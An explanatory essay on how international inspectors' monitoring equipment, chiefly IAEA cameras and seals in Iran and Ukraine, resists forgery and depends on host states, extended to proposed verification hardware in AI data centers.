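# Inspector-Owned Monitoring Equipment and the Host State's Power to Disable It

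## Inspectors' equipment on another state's territory

On 9 June 2022, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, took down their own surveillance cameras at three sites in Iran. Iran had announced in a letter the day before that all 27 cameras it had accepted under a 2015 nuclear deal, including these, would be removed, and had asked for inspectors to attend. The inspectors stored the cameras and their data at the same sites under IAEA seals, according to the director general's report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). The cameras no longer recorded anything, but nobody disputed that they belonged to the agency, and Iran's own letter called them the "Agency's cameras".

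International inspectors cannot be at every facility all year, so they leave monitoring equipment behind. The equipment usually belongs to the inspector, the foreign or international body that checks compliance. The building, electricity, data line and guards belong to the host, which here means the state where the facility is located and the operators it can command. This arrangement is routine in nuclear verification, and some researchers now propose it for the data centers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

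### What the IAEA installs, and why

The IAEA calls its checks "safeguards". A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency tests the declaration by visiting, measuring, taking samples and watching. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

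The IAEA recorded 14,302 days of field verification in 2023 across 1,367 facilities and other locations, an average of about ten days each. It visits more often where a state could quickly turn its material into a weapon. Even so, at most sites on most days the agency has nobody there and can learn what happened only from its equipment or the state's own reports.

IAEA cameras record activity in places where nuclear material or sensitive machinery moves. The agency's *Safeguards Surveillance Laboratory* (2015) describes its own laboratory, where staff prepare, calibrate and test each camera before technicians install it. Inspectors later collect the recordings on a visit or receive them at headquarters over a data link.

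Seals are simpler and far more numerous. A seal shows whether somebody has opened what it closes, such as a container of uranium, a critical piece of plant machinery or a cabinet that holds the agency's own instruments, but it does not keep anyone out. Inspectors had to send one older type back to headquarters to learn whether it was intact. The agency is replacing it with a type that they can check on the spot.

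Unattended sensors, which include radiation detectors and other devices, take measurements with no inspector in the room. At Natanz in Iran, the agency had a device that tracked uranium enrichment (the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) while the plant was operating. It also had a flow meter at a heavy water plant at Khondab. At a few storage sites elsewhere, it has installed laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a marked-off area, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask separately.

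Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the latest count of this equipment, drawn from a video that the agency showed in Vienna in November 2026. During 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. The seal figure covers those that inspectors checked during the year, which may differ from the number in place. The only figure for sensors is older and rougher, and comes from an undated IAEA overview of its surveillance technology, which lists 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide. The agency's full register of safeguards property, which also includes computers and laboratory instruments, listed about 55,600 items in mid-2025. These items had cost more than €259 million and were located at headquarters and in 59 states.

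### Continuity of knowledge

The agency uses this equipment to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an inspector rely on earlier findings without measuring everything again.

An inspector measures the uranium in ten drums, seals each one and flies home. If all ten seals are intact when she returns a year later, last year's measurements still hold and she can finish in a morning. If one seal is broken, she no longer knows what is in that drum and has to measure it again, however careful the first measurement was. If a drum is missing, she cannot remeasure it.

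Cameras let inspectors monitor moving items without being present. Refuelling a common type of power reactor can take weeks, and the IAEA cites this as a case where a recording replaces an inspector's presence. The recording has to cover the whole operation because, once the operator has closed the reactor vessel, nobody can count the fuel inside without reopening it. An hour of missing footage may therefore leave a doubt that inspectors cannot easily resolve on a later visit.

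By June 2026, the agency's inspectors had been away from most Iranian sites for a year. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported for Reuters that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any visit was to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. Inspectors can carry those measurements forward where the seals have held. Otherwise, they know only what was there a year earlier, and the material could have been moved since.

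Equipment can also keep monitoring a site when inspectors cannot reach it. In its 2025 report on safeguards, the IAEA credited remote data collection, surveillance and unattended monitoring with a "vital role" in maintaining continuity of knowledge where its inspectors' physical access had suffered, particularly in Ukraine. That is about the best case for leaving devices behind, but it depends on the devices staying in place and switched on.

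### Two legal footings

An inspector needs a legal basis to install a camera in someone else's plant, and the IAEA had two such bases in Iran at the same time.

The first is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a binding treaty that covers all the nuclear material in a state. States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must conclude one with the agency. Iran's has been in force since 15 May 1974. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked its nuclear sites, Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state could not suspend implementation of the agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records his position.

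The other basis for inspectors' equipment is the host state's consent to more monitoring than its safeguards agreement requires. Iran accepted such monitoring, along with limits on its nuclear programme, in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal with six powers, in return for sanctions relief. The extra monitoring covered workshops that made centrifuge parts and the heavy water plant at Khondab, which the IAEA does not class as a nuclear facility. A safeguards agreement that follows nuclear material gives inspectors little claim to a permanent camera at such sites. The IAEA described the JCPOA measures as voluntary.

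According to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, Grossi told reporters in June 2022 that the removal covered the 27 JCPOA cameras but not about 40 others that the agency operated under the safeguards agreement. The agency owned both sets, and both were in Iran, but their legal basis determined which cameras were removed.

The additional protocol, an optional treaty that gives the agency wider access to information and places, lies between the two. It binds a state that has brought it into force, as 144 states had done by mid-2025. Iran signed one in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally for some years and stopped in February 2021. "Voluntary" can therefore mean that a state chooses to take on a duty, or that it may drop the duty when it likes. A camera is at risk of being disabled only when the duty is voluntary in the second sense.

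A binding agreement makes removing equipment a breach, which gives the inspector grounds to complain and other states grounds to act, but it does not ensure that the equipment keeps working or that inspectors get access. In its report of June 2026, the IAEA listed 22 nuclear facilities that Iran had declared under its binding agreement. During the reporting period, its inspectors had been able to visit only those at the Bushehr power plant. Iran argued that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA rejects the legal half of that argument, but its inspectors still could not visit the other facilities.

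### Four things that "ownership" can mean

To say that a camera in Natanz is "the IAEA's" runs together four questions, and the answers can point to different parties.

Title, in the plain legal sense, means ownership of the device. It determines who pays for repairs and gives the owner a claim if someone breaks or keeps the device. It is a weaker guide to whether the device can be trusted. The IAEA shares some equipment, which it calls joint-use equipment, with state and regional authorities, and those authorities supply some of the cameras. If the agency can rely on recordings from a camera that another body provided, its confidence must come from something other than ownership.

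Much of the value of inspector ownership comes from control of the keys and software. A current IAEA camera holds cryptographic keys, secret numbers it uses to protect its images, inside a core designed to reveal tampering. Anyone who could copy the keys or rewrite the software could make the camera produce false images that pass every check, even if the inspector owned the camera. If only the inspector controls the keys, it can tell a genuine record from a forged one even after the host has handled the record.

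Physical custody means control over the place where the equipment stands and over who may touch it. The host nearly always has this, since the equipment is in its building. The agency owns the equipment but now uses data links to take inventory of its systems in the field, partly to save inspectors from having to look for them.

The IAEA does not always possess the recordings its own equipment makes. In 2023 it monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission, so a copy of each record soon left the host's territory. At other sites the recordings stay in the equipment until an inspector comes. For more than a year from February 2021, the agency's JCPOA cameras kept recording and its staff serviced them every three months, but under a temporary understanding with Iran the data stayed in the country under seal. The agency was to get the use of the data if and when Iran returned to the deal.

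By the evening of 9 June 2022, control of the cameras and their data at the three sites was split between the IAEA and Iran. The IAEA owned the cameras and presumably still controlled their keys, while Iran controlled the rooms where the data was stored under an IAEA seal. The agency needed Iran's permission to reach the data, and Iran could not open the seal without leaving a trace.

### The proposal for AI data centers

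An AI data center is a building or campus filled with racks of specialized processors, joined by fast cables so that thousands can work on a single computation. Developers use these centers to train AI models and then run the finished models for users. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using vast amounts of data, over weeks or months. A large site uses so much electricity and needs so much cooling that it is hard to hide from satellites. It is much harder to tell from outside what the processors are computing, because a hall training a new model can look like one answering customers' questions.

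Suppose two rival states agreed to limit the size of training runs, or to pause certain kinds of training. Each would want evidence that the other's processors were doing only permitted work. The operator keeps logs but could falsify them. Checking software has a similar weakness if it runs on machines the host administers. Some researchers therefore propose that the inspector bring its own hardware: network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable, along with power sensors, cameras and seals to show that nobody has moved or rewired the processors. Researchers in this field call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier", terms borrowed from cryptography.

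The nuclear precedent carries over to data centers, but the host's security needs complicate it. A data center's operator has good reason to keep some of its contents secret, including models and customers' data. Even a host that intends to comply will want a say over any foreign device on its network and any cable that leaves the building. Much the same control that a host needs for its own security would also let it disable the monitoring equipment if it wanted to cheat.

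As of late 2026, inspector-owned equipment in AI data centers is only a proposal, and no known international agreement requires it. There is therefore no record of how host states treat such equipment in data centers, so the evidence must come mostly from nuclear inspection.

When the host controls everything around a device, the value of owning it depends on how well ownership secures integrity and availability. Integrity means that nobody can alter or forge a record without the inspector noticing. Availability means that the equipment keeps recording and that its records reach the inspector. The IAEA put availability above 99.9 percent for its digital surveillance, unattended monitoring and other field systems in the year to June 2025. It calculates this figure as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. Under that formula, a working camera stored under seal at Esfahan would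 probably not count as a failure, even though it isn't recording.

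## What ownership protects: records the host cannot forge

Suppose the IAEA has mounted a camera above a store of uranium drums, and the camera takes a picture every ten minutes. The host owns the room, the cable and every computer between the camera and the border. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978), an early paper on computer security, assumes that an intruder can place a computer on every communication path and then alter, copy, replay or invent messages. Needham and Schroeder admitted that this might seem extreme, but the host in this example already has that access.

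The inspector can still get records from that camera that the host cannot fake, because the camera carries out a few protective steps before a record reaches anything the host controls.

### From picture to signed record

The camera takes a picture and adds a counter, which goes up by one with each record, and the time from its own clock. Say this is record 4,817, made at 14:20.

The camera then links the record to the one before it by means of a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint, 64 characters long in one common method, that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The camera copies the hash of record 4,816 into record 4,817 and only then calculates the hash of record 4,817. Each record therefore depends on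 all the earlier ones, which is why engineers call the result a hash chain. If mₙ is picture number n and tₙ is its time, the hash is

hₙ = H(n, tₙ, mₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function.

Next, the camera signs the hash. A digital signature uses a private key and a matching public key, which are very large numbers that a computer generates together. The camera combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that hash, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. The inspector can therefore safely give the public key to the host or publish it.

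Without the private key, a forger has to guess. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, explained the odds in *The Practice of Authentication* (1986). His smallest example has two possible readings and four possible messages. The secret shared by sender and receiver makes only two of the messages acceptable, so a blind guess succeeds half the time. Longer secrets make guessing much less likely to succeed. In one US military procedure, the National Security Agency (NSA) distributed matching sealed packets, each containing a short random sequence. The sender opened a packet, added the sequence to the end of the message and encrypted both together. The receiver opened the matching packet and accepted the message only if the decrypted text ended with the same sequence. With a sequence of r bits, an opponent who could not break the cipher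 had one chance in 2ʳ of getting a false message accepted, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

The packets also showed whether anyone had opened them early. The camera's private key needs the same protection, so it sits in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing designed to show if anyone has opened it. A passive enclosure retains a mark that the inspector can find later, while an active one uses power to detect an intrusion as it happens. The IAEA's current cameras have both kinds, along with three layers of cryptographic protection. An active mechanism protects the keys, the critical electronics and the optical sensor.

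Active mechanisms of this sort commonly erase the keys when they detect an intrusion. The camera can then no longer sign anything, so an attempt to forge the record results in no record. This sacrifices availability to protect integrity, which is usually the right choice for an inspector, who would notice a missing record but not a forged one with a valid signature.

The camera finally stores the signed record or sends it to the inspector.

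### What the inspector sees when the host interferes

If somebody moved a drum at 14:20, the host could try to hide the move by editing record 4,817 so that the drum appears to be in its place. The inspector would then calculate the hash of the edited record and find that the signature does not match. Without the private key, the host cannot produce a matching signature for an edited record or an entirely invented one.

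If the host deletes record 4,817 instead, the counter jumps from 4,816 to 4,818, and record 4,818 contains the hash of a record that the inspector does not have. The inspector cannot recover the picture but knows which one is missing.

The host could also resend yesterday's 14:20 picture. Its signature is genuine because the camera made it, but it has yesterday's time and the number 4,673, and the inspector already has a record with that number. Simmons counted the check for repeats as part of authentication, which requires that a message come from its supposed sender, be unaltered, and not repeat one the receiver has already accepted. The camera must keep its count through a power cut, because if the counter restarted at 1, two genuine records could have the same number.

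The hash chain matters most if somebody later gets hold of the private key. A thief who extracts it in December could sign new versions of November's pictures with the right numbers and times. But if the inspector received even one hash at the end of November, the new pictures would not lead to it. The stolen key is therefore useful only for forging records made after the last hash that the inspector holds. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, raises a similar option for AI data centers. The inspector's devices would sign a single hash of all their records so far, so that the host could not quietly drop some of them on the way out.

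Blocking is harder to deal with, because it leaves the inspector with nothing to check. Suppose the host lets record 4,817 through and stops everything after it. Every record the inspector holds is genuine, the counter has no gaps and the chain is complete. A gap would show only if a later record arrived, so for a while the inspector cannot tell whether the line has been cut or is just slow.

A heartbeat limits how long a cut in communication can go unnoticed. It is a signed message that the device sends at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened, and it ideally includes the latest counter and hash. If the device sends one every T minutes and a message takes at most D minutes to arrive, the inspector will notice a cut within T + D minutes.

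An inspector might receive heartbeats sent every hour on the hour, with a maximum delay of five minutes. If the host cuts the line at 14:01, the inspector has no reason for alarm until 15:05, 64 minutes later, when the 15:00 heartbeat is overdue. If the host cuts it at 14:59, the wait is six minutes. Detecting blocked messages is an old idea in computer security. In *Encryption-Based Protection Protocols for Interactive User-Computer Communication*, Kent designed protocols that detect an intruder who blocks messages as well as one who changes them.

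More frequent heartbeats shorten T but don't change D. If the inspector sets D too low, ordinary network trouble will keep raising alarms, but a high D lets the host hold back every message for almost that long without raising one. The inspector can test for this delay by sending the device a fresh random number to sign, since nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.

At a site without a data link, no heartbeat reaches the inspector, so T becomes the time until the next visit. The agency's staff serviced the cameras in Iran every three months from 2021, so a host that wanted to conceal a stoppage could have had most of three months to do it.

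### Seismic stations for a test ban

Simmons and others at Sandia worked out much of this reasoning for equipment that detects nuclear explosions. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. From far away, a small underground explosion can be hard to tell from an earthquake. One remedy was for each country to place unmanned seismic stations inside the other's territory, which would send their readings home.

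The inspector feared that the host would replace the trace of an explosion with one that showed no explosion. The host feared that a foreign device on its soil would send out signals it could not read, so it could not be sure they described only the movement of the ground. These fears fitted a much older dispute. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass wrote that the United States regarded promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while the Soviet Union regarded checking military activities before any disarmament as espionage. Much the same two demands appear in later work on measuring nuclear weapons. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron start from the requirement that both parties trust the equipment, and they name the protection of sensitive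 information as the host's main concern.

Encrypting everything would have satisfied only the inspector, so Simmons separated authenticity from secrecy. The inspector needs to know that the readings came unchanged from its own sensor, but it does not need to hide them, because the host could record the same ground movement by burying its own seismometer next to the station. The station can therefore send its readings unencrypted with a proof of origin attached, and the host can read all of the data before it leaves the country.

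This fails if both ends share one secret, as they did with the military packets, because a host given the secret to check the station's messages could also forge them. Simmons described a legitimate receiver who misuses this power as a particularly difficult opponent. Public-key signatures, which were new in the late 1970s, solved this problem because the host receives only the key for checking messages, not the key for signing them.

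A signing key that only the inspector controls protects the inspector from forgery by the host, but it gives other states no proof against a false accusation. An inspector that keeps a copy of the key could sign the trace of an explosion that never happened and accuse the host, and a third state could not tell who was lying. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, offers a solution that presumes both host and monitor are deceitful. He joined two or more private authentication channels so that each participant had to trust only the part it had contributed, and nobody could make an undetectable forgery unless all the parties conspired. He concluded that no data need be secret from anyone and that outside arbiters could be persuaded that the data were authentic.

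The host could still fear hidden signals after reading the data, because a signature is itself a string of digits that looks random. In 1978, the United States, as host, was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that the Soviet side needed signatures that it could verify and the Americans could not forge. He discovered that such signatures could carry hidden information. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the Soviet Union could have used them to learn where the missiles were, which would have made the scheme worthless. The NSA accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

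Cankaya's draft shows what prevention might involve in a data center. The host keeps its own copy of the monitored traffic and recalculates each hash to confirm that the inspector's device has sent out only the hashes. The device does not send timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Instead, the host and the inspector each record when a hash arrives.

Authentication later became standard in test-ban monitoring. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended it for all critical stations in the International Monitoring System, the global network that monitors for nuclear explosions. The paper favored public-key methods because many states would need to check the data. By 1999, stations needed data authentication to be certified, according to another Sandia paper, *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide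 Stations*. Host states own and operate these stations under the test-ban treaty, so confidence in the data has to come from the keys and enclosures.

### Staged scenes and stolen keys

Simmons called his 1988 scheme a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a sound data acquisition system already existed and dealt only with what somebody might do to the data afterwards. A valid signature shows that a particular camera made a picture and that nobody has changed it since. If the host stages the scene in front of the lens, the camera will still sign the picture, and the signature will be valid. Cryptography cannot detect the staging, so inspectors have to open drums, take measurements and compare different kinds of sensor.

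The private key is the other weak point. A later Sandia report, *Authentication Without Secrets*, notes that protecting a secret requires either a physical barrier or encryption with another secret key, which then needs protection too. However many keys the designer adds, the last one depends on a physical barrier, and here that barrier is in the host's building.

A state with good laboratories and months between inspections has a better chance of defeating an enclosure than a thief with one night. Cankaya doubts that tamper detection can be guaranteed soon, if ever, against a highly capable state whose full abilities are unknown. His design therefore adds cameras, sensors or vetted guards to watch the monitoring devices. He notes that a state could secretly practice on copies of the equipment and then use only an attack that had proved reliable. It would still have to defeat every layer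 of protection at once, each time it cheated.

After a long absence, inspectors therefore have to examine the enclosure before they rely on the signatures. If they cannot rule out that someone copied the key, they can still trust the records up to the last hash they received, but any later records are in doubt.

### Covert cheating and open denial

So far, the host has wanted to be believed. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formally defines this kind of opponent as a party that may break the rules in any way but does not want to be caught. Cryptographers had mostly worked with two other models, a "semi-honest" party that follows the rules while trying to learn more than it should, and a "malicious" party that will do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought their model suited many business, political and diplomatic settings, where participants cannot be trusted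 to behave honestly but also cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure.

Their definition includes a number called the deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a party follows a strategy that succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. They did not assume that any particular ε would deter everyone, since a party weighs the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating. Cankaya turns this into a simple rule. Cheating is deterred when

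q × C > G

where q is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. If a forged record would gain the host 10 units and exposure would cost it 50, any chance of detection above 20 percent is enough.

The chance of detection also grows with the number of forgeries. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of catching each forgery, and the host needs 60 forgeries to hide its activity, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. This calculation assumes the forgeries are independent, which favors the inspector, because a host that has perfected one method on a copy of the equipment may well succeed 60 times in a row.

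Covert cheating means breaking the rules while trying to appear compliant, whereas open denial means stopping or removing the monitoring in plain sight. Signatures, counters and enclosures work against covert cheating because they push q close to 1 for anyone who tampers with a record without the key. Krass's SIPRI book likewise treats deterrence through a credible threat of discovery as one of the two basic purposes of verification.

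A host that chooses open denial has accepted that it will be discovered, so q is 1 and the rule becomes C > G. The host is deterred only if the consequences of being seen outweigh the gain, and a better camera changes neither. If the gain is 10 and other states would impose a penalty of only 5, the host will switch off even a camera that nobody could fool. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) likewise says of treaties in general that detecting a breach is not enough without clear and assured consequences for the state responsible.

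Even in Aumann and Lindell's idealized model, where everyone has access to a perfectly trustworthy third party, a participant can still abort. No protocol can stop a participant from leaving, so the best it can do is let the others know who left.

Cankaya's draft makes the strongest argument that shutdowns are only a minor threat to a monitoring system. He writes that a cheating host can't simply shut down the inspector's hardware, because the inspector would notice that the expected hashes had stopped. The host also has to make the hardware produce plausible output, and that forged output has to survive later checks, since the inspector can return to old records with better software.

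This argument is convincing when the host wants to cheat in secret. The host can easily switch off the device, but heartbeats and signatures make it very hard to forge records that would hide the shutdown. However, the argument assumes, as Cankaya states openly, that even in the worst case the members of an agreement want any evasion to stay hidden. A host that doesn't need secrecy only has to switch off the device. Iran had no need to forge images when it had the JCPOA cameras removed in June 2022. That monitoring was voluntary, but the case still shows that a state may be willing to end monitoring openly.

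A host can also switch off the equipment and call it a malfunction. Aumann and Lindell considered this excuse for computers, and their definitions allow a party that halts midway to be treated as a cheat. They argue that an honest computer can save its work to disk, restart and continue, so an irreversible crash at a critical moment would be highly suspicious. They also offer a stricter definition that never treats an honest halt as cheating, but warn that it may be too demanding to meet.

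Their answer works less well for a camera. A computer can resume a calculation where it stopped without losing anything, but a camera that restarts after six hours has no footage of those hours. Even if the host can prove that the power failure was genuine, the inspector will still not know what happened in the room during that time.

Cankaya accepts that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a fault. But an agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every fault as deliberate. He wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on an investigation to decide whether the cause was error or malice, but he doesn't specify what the investigation would involve. Until the parties settle that, a host that wants a few unobserved hours has good reason to stage a power failure rather than forge a picture, because the likely consequences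 of being noticed are milder.

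## What the host supplies: power, data links, servicing and custody

Even a camera whose records nobody can forge depends on the host to keep working. The camera above the uranium drums uses the host's electricity and sends its pictures over a line that crosses the host's territory. Technicians need the host's permission to visit it, and it records only what the host leaves in front of the lens. The host can withdraw any of these, but the effects arrive at very different speeds. A camera may run for weeks without mains power, while a sandbag in front of the lens blocks its view immediately.

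Safeguards law has few rules on most of what the host supplies. Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a model text that the IAEA published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. It entitles the agency to use its own equipment for independent measurement and surveillance, but the agency needs the state's agreement to install a camera or put a seal on a container. The two sides write that agreement into "subsidiary arrangements", which are detailed and usually confidential documents on how safeguards work at each facility. The state must also help inspectors obtain the local services they need, and IAEA guidance for states describes cooperation as "explicitly required" under these agreements. But the model text has no clause about keeping the agency's cameras powered, so the practical terms depend on the subsidiary arrangements and the operator's goodwill.

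### Power

The operator normally powers the camera, the cabinet that collects its pictures and the network equipment that sends them out. If the mains fail, the camera runs on its own battery, and the cabinet has a backup supply too. The IAEA says the batteries in its current cameras can last for "extended periods without access to external power", but does not say how many days.

A camera's battery life would be hard to give as a single number, because taking pictures more often drains the battery faster and an old battery holds less charge than a new one. The agency may also prefer to keep the number vague, because a host that knew the battery lasted exactly 40 days would know how long to leave the power off to stop the camera.

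While the data link works, the equipment can report its condition, so if a camera switches to its battery, the inspector may find out in time to complain. Without a link, she finds out on her next visit. The problem is worse when one power cut stops both the camera's mains supply and the network equipment. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event stops several safeguards at once. The camera keeps recording on its battery, but from headquarters the inspector cannot distinguish it from a smashed one.

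A poor electrical supply can corrupt data even if the power never goes out. When engineers tested an earlier generation of digital safeguards cameras in the 1990s, one camera began to produce corrupted data, and they suspected improper grounding between the camera and its server. They saw no other failure in 170 camera-months of field testing. At a less cooperative site, an inspector who found corrupted pictures would have had to consider whether the host had caused the fault deliberately.

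Even with its own battery, the camera depends on the host to light the room. Russian forces seized Chornobyl, the closed Ukrainian power plant where a reactor exploded in 1986, on 24 February 2022, and on 9 March the site lost its connection to the electricity grid. Diesel generators with two days' fuel then powered systems important for safety, but the operator could not maintain ventilation, radiation monitoring or normal lighting, according to the IAEA's *Update 17* (2022). More fuel arrived within days, and the agency later recovered the data from all its unattended equipment at the site, so the devices evidently kept running on generators, batteries or both.

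An operator short of diesel for its generators will power its safety systems before the inspectors' cameras, and inspectors would want it to. This makes a staged power failure easier to excuse. The general duty to cooperate would forbid the operator from deliberately cutting power to the cameras, but a real blackout does not breach that duty. An inspector who suspects that a blackout was staged has to show that the rest of the building had electricity at the time.

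### Data links

The IAEA's remote data transmission systems send pictures to its headquarters in Vienna as the equipment takes them. In Ukraine, the agency had such systems at every nuclear power plant and the associated stores of spent fuel. Inspectors in Vienna used the data to check that no nuclear material had left a site without notice. The agency relies on these links in its annual planning and visits less often where they work. This reduces travel and disruption to the operator, but the agency loses more information when a link breaks than it would have when inspectors visited more often.

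The camera keeps recording if the data link breaks. The current system stores copies on a memory card inside the camera and on other devices in the cabinet, and it can send the backlog when the link returns. The host still can't alter the stored pictures, but the inspector sees them late. If a drum leaves the store in March, she may not see the picture until May, and by then the drum could be anywhere.

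The war in Ukraine tested this arrangement. On 9 March 2022, the IAEA's *Update 16* (2022) reported that the agency had in recent days stopped receiving data from its monitoring equipment at Chornobyl and at Zaporizhzhya, the country's largest nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had taken on 4 March. The agency did not know why. The equipment was built to store data locally, but Grossi said its storage capacity and working state were uncertain, so the agency could not tell whether it was still recording.

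The agency later dated the break at Chornobyl to 27 February, ten days before the announcement. The site lost its outside power on the day of the announcement, so the blackout can't have caused the break. The cause remains unclear.

Transmission from Zaporizhzhya was working again by about 11 March, according to the IAEA. Transmission from Chornobyl remained down even after Russian forces withdrew on 31 March. Agency staff visited the site on 26 and 27 April, installed a satellite link and upgraded the monitoring equipment. In early May, the IAEA's *Update 74* (2022) reported that staff had fully recovered the data from all unattended systems there, and *Update 75* (2022) soon afterwards reported that transmission was fully restored.

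The equipment had therefore stored its records for about 58 days without a data link. This is a rough public figure for its minimum endurance, since the staff arrived before anything ran out. The agency based its conclusions on inspection as well as the recordings. Its inspectors verified the nuclear material at Chornobyl during the April visit, and the agency credited this check with re-establishing continuity of knowledge there.

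Zaporizhzhya lost its data link to the IAEA twice more that summer, from 30 May to 12 June and from 25 June to 1 July. The agency called the earlier break a "technical interruption" and, in the IAEA's *Update 84* (2022), attributed the later one to a disruption of the plant's communication systems. Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, blamed the occupying forces for the later break. According to its *Connection between Zaporizhzhya NPP and IAEA is reestablished* (2022), they had cut off Vodafone, the mobile operator the IAEA paid to carry its data, in Enerhodar, the town beside the plant. Energoatom's *The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored* (2022) attributes the earlier break to the shutdown of every Ukrainian mobile network in the town. Energoatom restored the link while those networks were still down, presumably by another route.

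Energoatom is probably right about how the link failed, because its account fits the IAEA's vaguer one and names a specific carrier. But it had a strong motive to blame the occupiers, and it dates the first repair to 10 June, two days earlier than the IAEA does. If its account is right, the IAEA stopped receiving monitoring data from six reactors because somebody shut down a town's mobile phone service, perhaps for military reasons, without anyone needing to touch the inspector's equipment or even think about it.

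The records survived again. Energoatom said that servers at the plant had kept all the data from the first summer break. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that the agency was downloading the images so that inspectors could confirm nothing had been lost. In September, the IAEA (2022) told its member states that it had ultimately recovered all safeguards data from both sites. This result is encouraging for anyone designing such equipment, because several wartime breaks, one of them two months long, delayed the data without destroying it.

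Data links are also the only dependency that the law addresses specifically. Under Article 14 of the model additional protocol, the state must "permit and protect free communications" between the agency's inspectors and its offices, expressly including transmissions from unattended devices. The agency has the right, in consultation with the state, to use international systems such as satellites, and transmissions must take account of the state's need to protect sensitive commercial and design information. The article does not require the state to build a line or to repair one by a deadline. INFCIRC/153 has no equivalent clause, so a state such as Iran, with a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, has not accepted this duty.

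Ukraine's additional protocol, which entered into force in January 2006, obliged it to provide the IAEA with a working data link. By March 2022 Ukraine could not carry out that duty at Chornobyl or Zaporizhzhya because Russian forces held both sites, and it had formally reported to the agency that it had lost control of the nuclear material there. Russia could now cut the link, but it was not a party to Ukraine's agreement with the agency.

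A satellite link avoids a telephone network that is broken or in hostile hands, but the dish still stands on the host's site, runs on the host's electricity and can break. By late June, two facilities at Chornobyl had stopped transmitting again, and this time the agency suspected its own equipment, which its technicians would have to travel there to fix.

### Servicing

Monitoring equipment slowly stops being useful if nobody services it. Storage fills up if there is no data link, batteries age, lenses get dirty, and inspectors have to check that seals and enclosures are intact. Whole generations of equipment also wear out. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (2016), IAEA staff members Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi wrote that the camera technology then in use dated from around 2007. They expected it to become obsolete and the agency to need new cameras from 2025. A host that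 refuses to let technicians replace old cameras can therefore wait for them to fail instead of sabotaging them.

The equipment can run unattended until it runs out of power, fills its storage or needs servicing, whichever comes first. Suppose a camera above a busy store takes a picture every minute and runs for 30 days on a full battery. At half a megabyte per picture, it produces 720 megabytes a day, so a 64-gigabyte memory card holds about 89 days of pictures. Technicians are due every 90 days and last came on 1 March. On 10 May, the host cuts both the power and the data link.

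The battery will then last until 9 June and the card until early August, but the next service is due on 30 May, 20 days away. If B is the remaining battery life, S the remaining storage life and V the time until the next service, the endurance E is

E = min(B, S, V) = min(30, 89, 20) = 20 days

The technicians are due on 30 May. If the host keeps them out, the camera will keep taking pictures until its battery runs out on 9 June, but from 30 May the inspector will be relying on parts that nobody has tested on schedule. A larger memory card would change neither date. If the battery has aged and holds only 60 percent of its charge, the camera will stop after 18 days, before the technicians are due. Taking one picture every ten minutes would make the memory card last nearly two and a half years, but somebody might then remove a drum between pictures.

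A host can also do harm by being slow, without refusing anything. In the example, a visa that takes six weeks arrives 12 days after the battery runs out.

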